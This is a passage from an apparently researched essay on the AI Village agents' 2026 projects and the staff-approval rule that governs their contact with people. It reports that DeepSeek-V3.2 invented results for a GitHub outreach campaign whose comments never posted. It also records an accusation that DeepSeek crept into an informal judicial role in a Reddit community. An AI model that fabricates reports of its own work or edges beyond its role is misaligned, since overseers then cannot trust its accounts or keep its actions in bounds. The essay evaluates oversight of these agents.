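GPT-5.5 had prepared a ranked list of journalists, but AI Digest does not mention any messages to them or requests for approval. The low turnout is therefore poor evidence about the contact rule, especially since most of the people who stayed away had already accepted the invitation.

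The agents were less dependable once the guests had arrived. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was rewriting its memory, and Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice. When a guest held up a coat hanger, three agents identified it as a utility knife, a piece of cloth or strap, and a blank white rectangle. Claude Fable 5, which had built one of the games, was absent because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export control directive. Schiavo and the other agents covered the gaps. The guests found some of this funny, but they knew they had come to an AI experiment, and a venue manager or a city official could not be expected to react the same way.

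### A first-aid site that almost nobody found

The following week, on 15 June, Tekofsky asked the agents to reduce global suffering as much as they could, a goal much like the one on poverty that had led them to email more than 50 charities in autumn 2025. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), this time they built the Help Kit, a website with free first-aid instructions for 14 emergencies, including choking, strokes and burns. The first version was online after 11 minutes, and readers could later print the guides or use them offline.

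The agents got the site listed on Bing but did not find a way to bring people to it. When Binksmith asked them to reconsider every hour whether their approach was working, each agent in the group reported a measured reach of about zero.

The contact rule may not explain why the Help Kit failed, since the benefits screener of October 2025 also failed despite dozens of emails. Judging by that result, the agents lost very little by not emailing organizations about the Help Kit, and the organizations had fewer emails to deal with. The agents could also have asked for approval to offer the guides to a first-aid charity, but AI Digest records no such request.

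Publishing medical information carries risk even when the agents contact no one. Kimi K2.6 proposed adding Spanish, French and Hindi versions to reach 2.4 billion more people. Opus 4.8 found that these versions were just the English text with a language label in front, so the agents did not publish them. The approval rule, which concerns messages and posts to people, might not have covered pages on the agents' own website.

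### Individual goals from July to November

From 6 July to 6 November, each agent pursued its own goal. AI Digest calls contact with people the clearest weakness of the period, and finds that narrow requests approved by staff worked better than broad campaigns. On 15 July, for instance, a researcher read an agent's results from a grammar experiment and replied that the agent's version of the finding was "stronger than mine". The agents' most important outside relationships either began without any effort by the agents or took months to develop.

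Honest labelling also helped. In August two correspondents, Runa Solberg and Muninn Alder, engaged warmly with Claude Opus 4.5 because it had explained the AI arrangement without being asked. Alder said this disclosure was the reason for answering at all, which shows that an agent can lose a reply by hiding what it is. Two friendly correspondents cannot show whether disclosure gets more answers overall than the human names used in 2025.

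Broad campaigns often achieved nothing, for reasons that had little to do with the rule. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran one on GitHub in September and reported posting seven comments in exchanges with project maintainers. Opus 4.8 discovered that none of them had appeared. A faulty command tool had failed without warning, and DeepSeek had invented the results. DeepSeek then lowered its score for its own work from 98.2 to about 30. Staff would have missed the attempt if they had counted only published comments. AI Digest does not say whether they had approved it.

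On 5 November Binksmith announced that the individual goals would end the next day and that a new goal would follow after a short break. AI Digest's account covers events only up to 6 November.

### Approvals, quarantined emails and complaints

The organizers have published no totals for requests, approvals or denials, and no count of agents that broke the rule. Judging by their titles, no posts in AI Village's newsletter archive up to 8 July cover how the approval system performed. The machine-written account of the autumn mentions about 14 approvals, a dozen of them for Gemini 3.1 Pro's nearly identical messages to game developers, and four dated denials. These counts can't be used to estimate reliably how often staff agreed, because the summarizing model chose events that made a good story.

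A researcher with access to AI Digest's dataset could probably do better, because a text search should find the approval tool's distinctive name. The timestamps would also show how long agents waited for an answer, which is the most direct measure of how much the system hindered them.

The email system may instead have caused part of that loss. Filters quarantined many of the confirmation emails to park volunteers in February, the comment for NIST in March, and emails to welfare researchers in July. AI Digest doesn't explain who or what held these messages back. Recipients' spam filters are one possibility, but senders seldom learn what those filters catch, and the agents knew about the quarantine.

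That points to a filter on the Village's own side, either one of Google's automatic checks or a setting the organizers had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble in late July fits this explanation. It had been emailing chapters of its novel to Opus 4.8, another agent in the Village, and had to switch to a different channel when the emails silently failed to arrive. If the organizers set up the filter, they were not relying on instructions alone. The filter was also crude, because it stopped emails to volunteers who had signed up and needed to know where to go.

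On 18 June, GitHub suspended the Village's shared organization, and the agents could not update their projects. The reason for the suspension is unknown, so it is not evidence of a complaint about the agents.

The complaints on record from 2026 are milder than those about the December emails. Besides the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum and Minuteandone's objection to the thank-you letters, two came from SimDemocracy, a Reddit community that runs a simulated government. Its ambassador corrected the agents' error about the community's election history. Later in August the ambassador accused DeepSeek-V3.2 of "salami slicing" its way into an informal judicial role. The approval rule offered SimDemocracy little protection because it mainly governs first contact, and the community was already in contact with the agents by then.

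No outsider in AI Digest's accounts of 2026 reacted as Pike, van Rossum and Abramov had. This could be because the rules worked, but the accounts are incomplete, and nobody has counted how many people the agents wrote to. Fewer complaints could also mean that filters stopped more of the agents' unwanted messages, or that annoyed recipients deleted them without complaining, rather than that the agents sent fewer.
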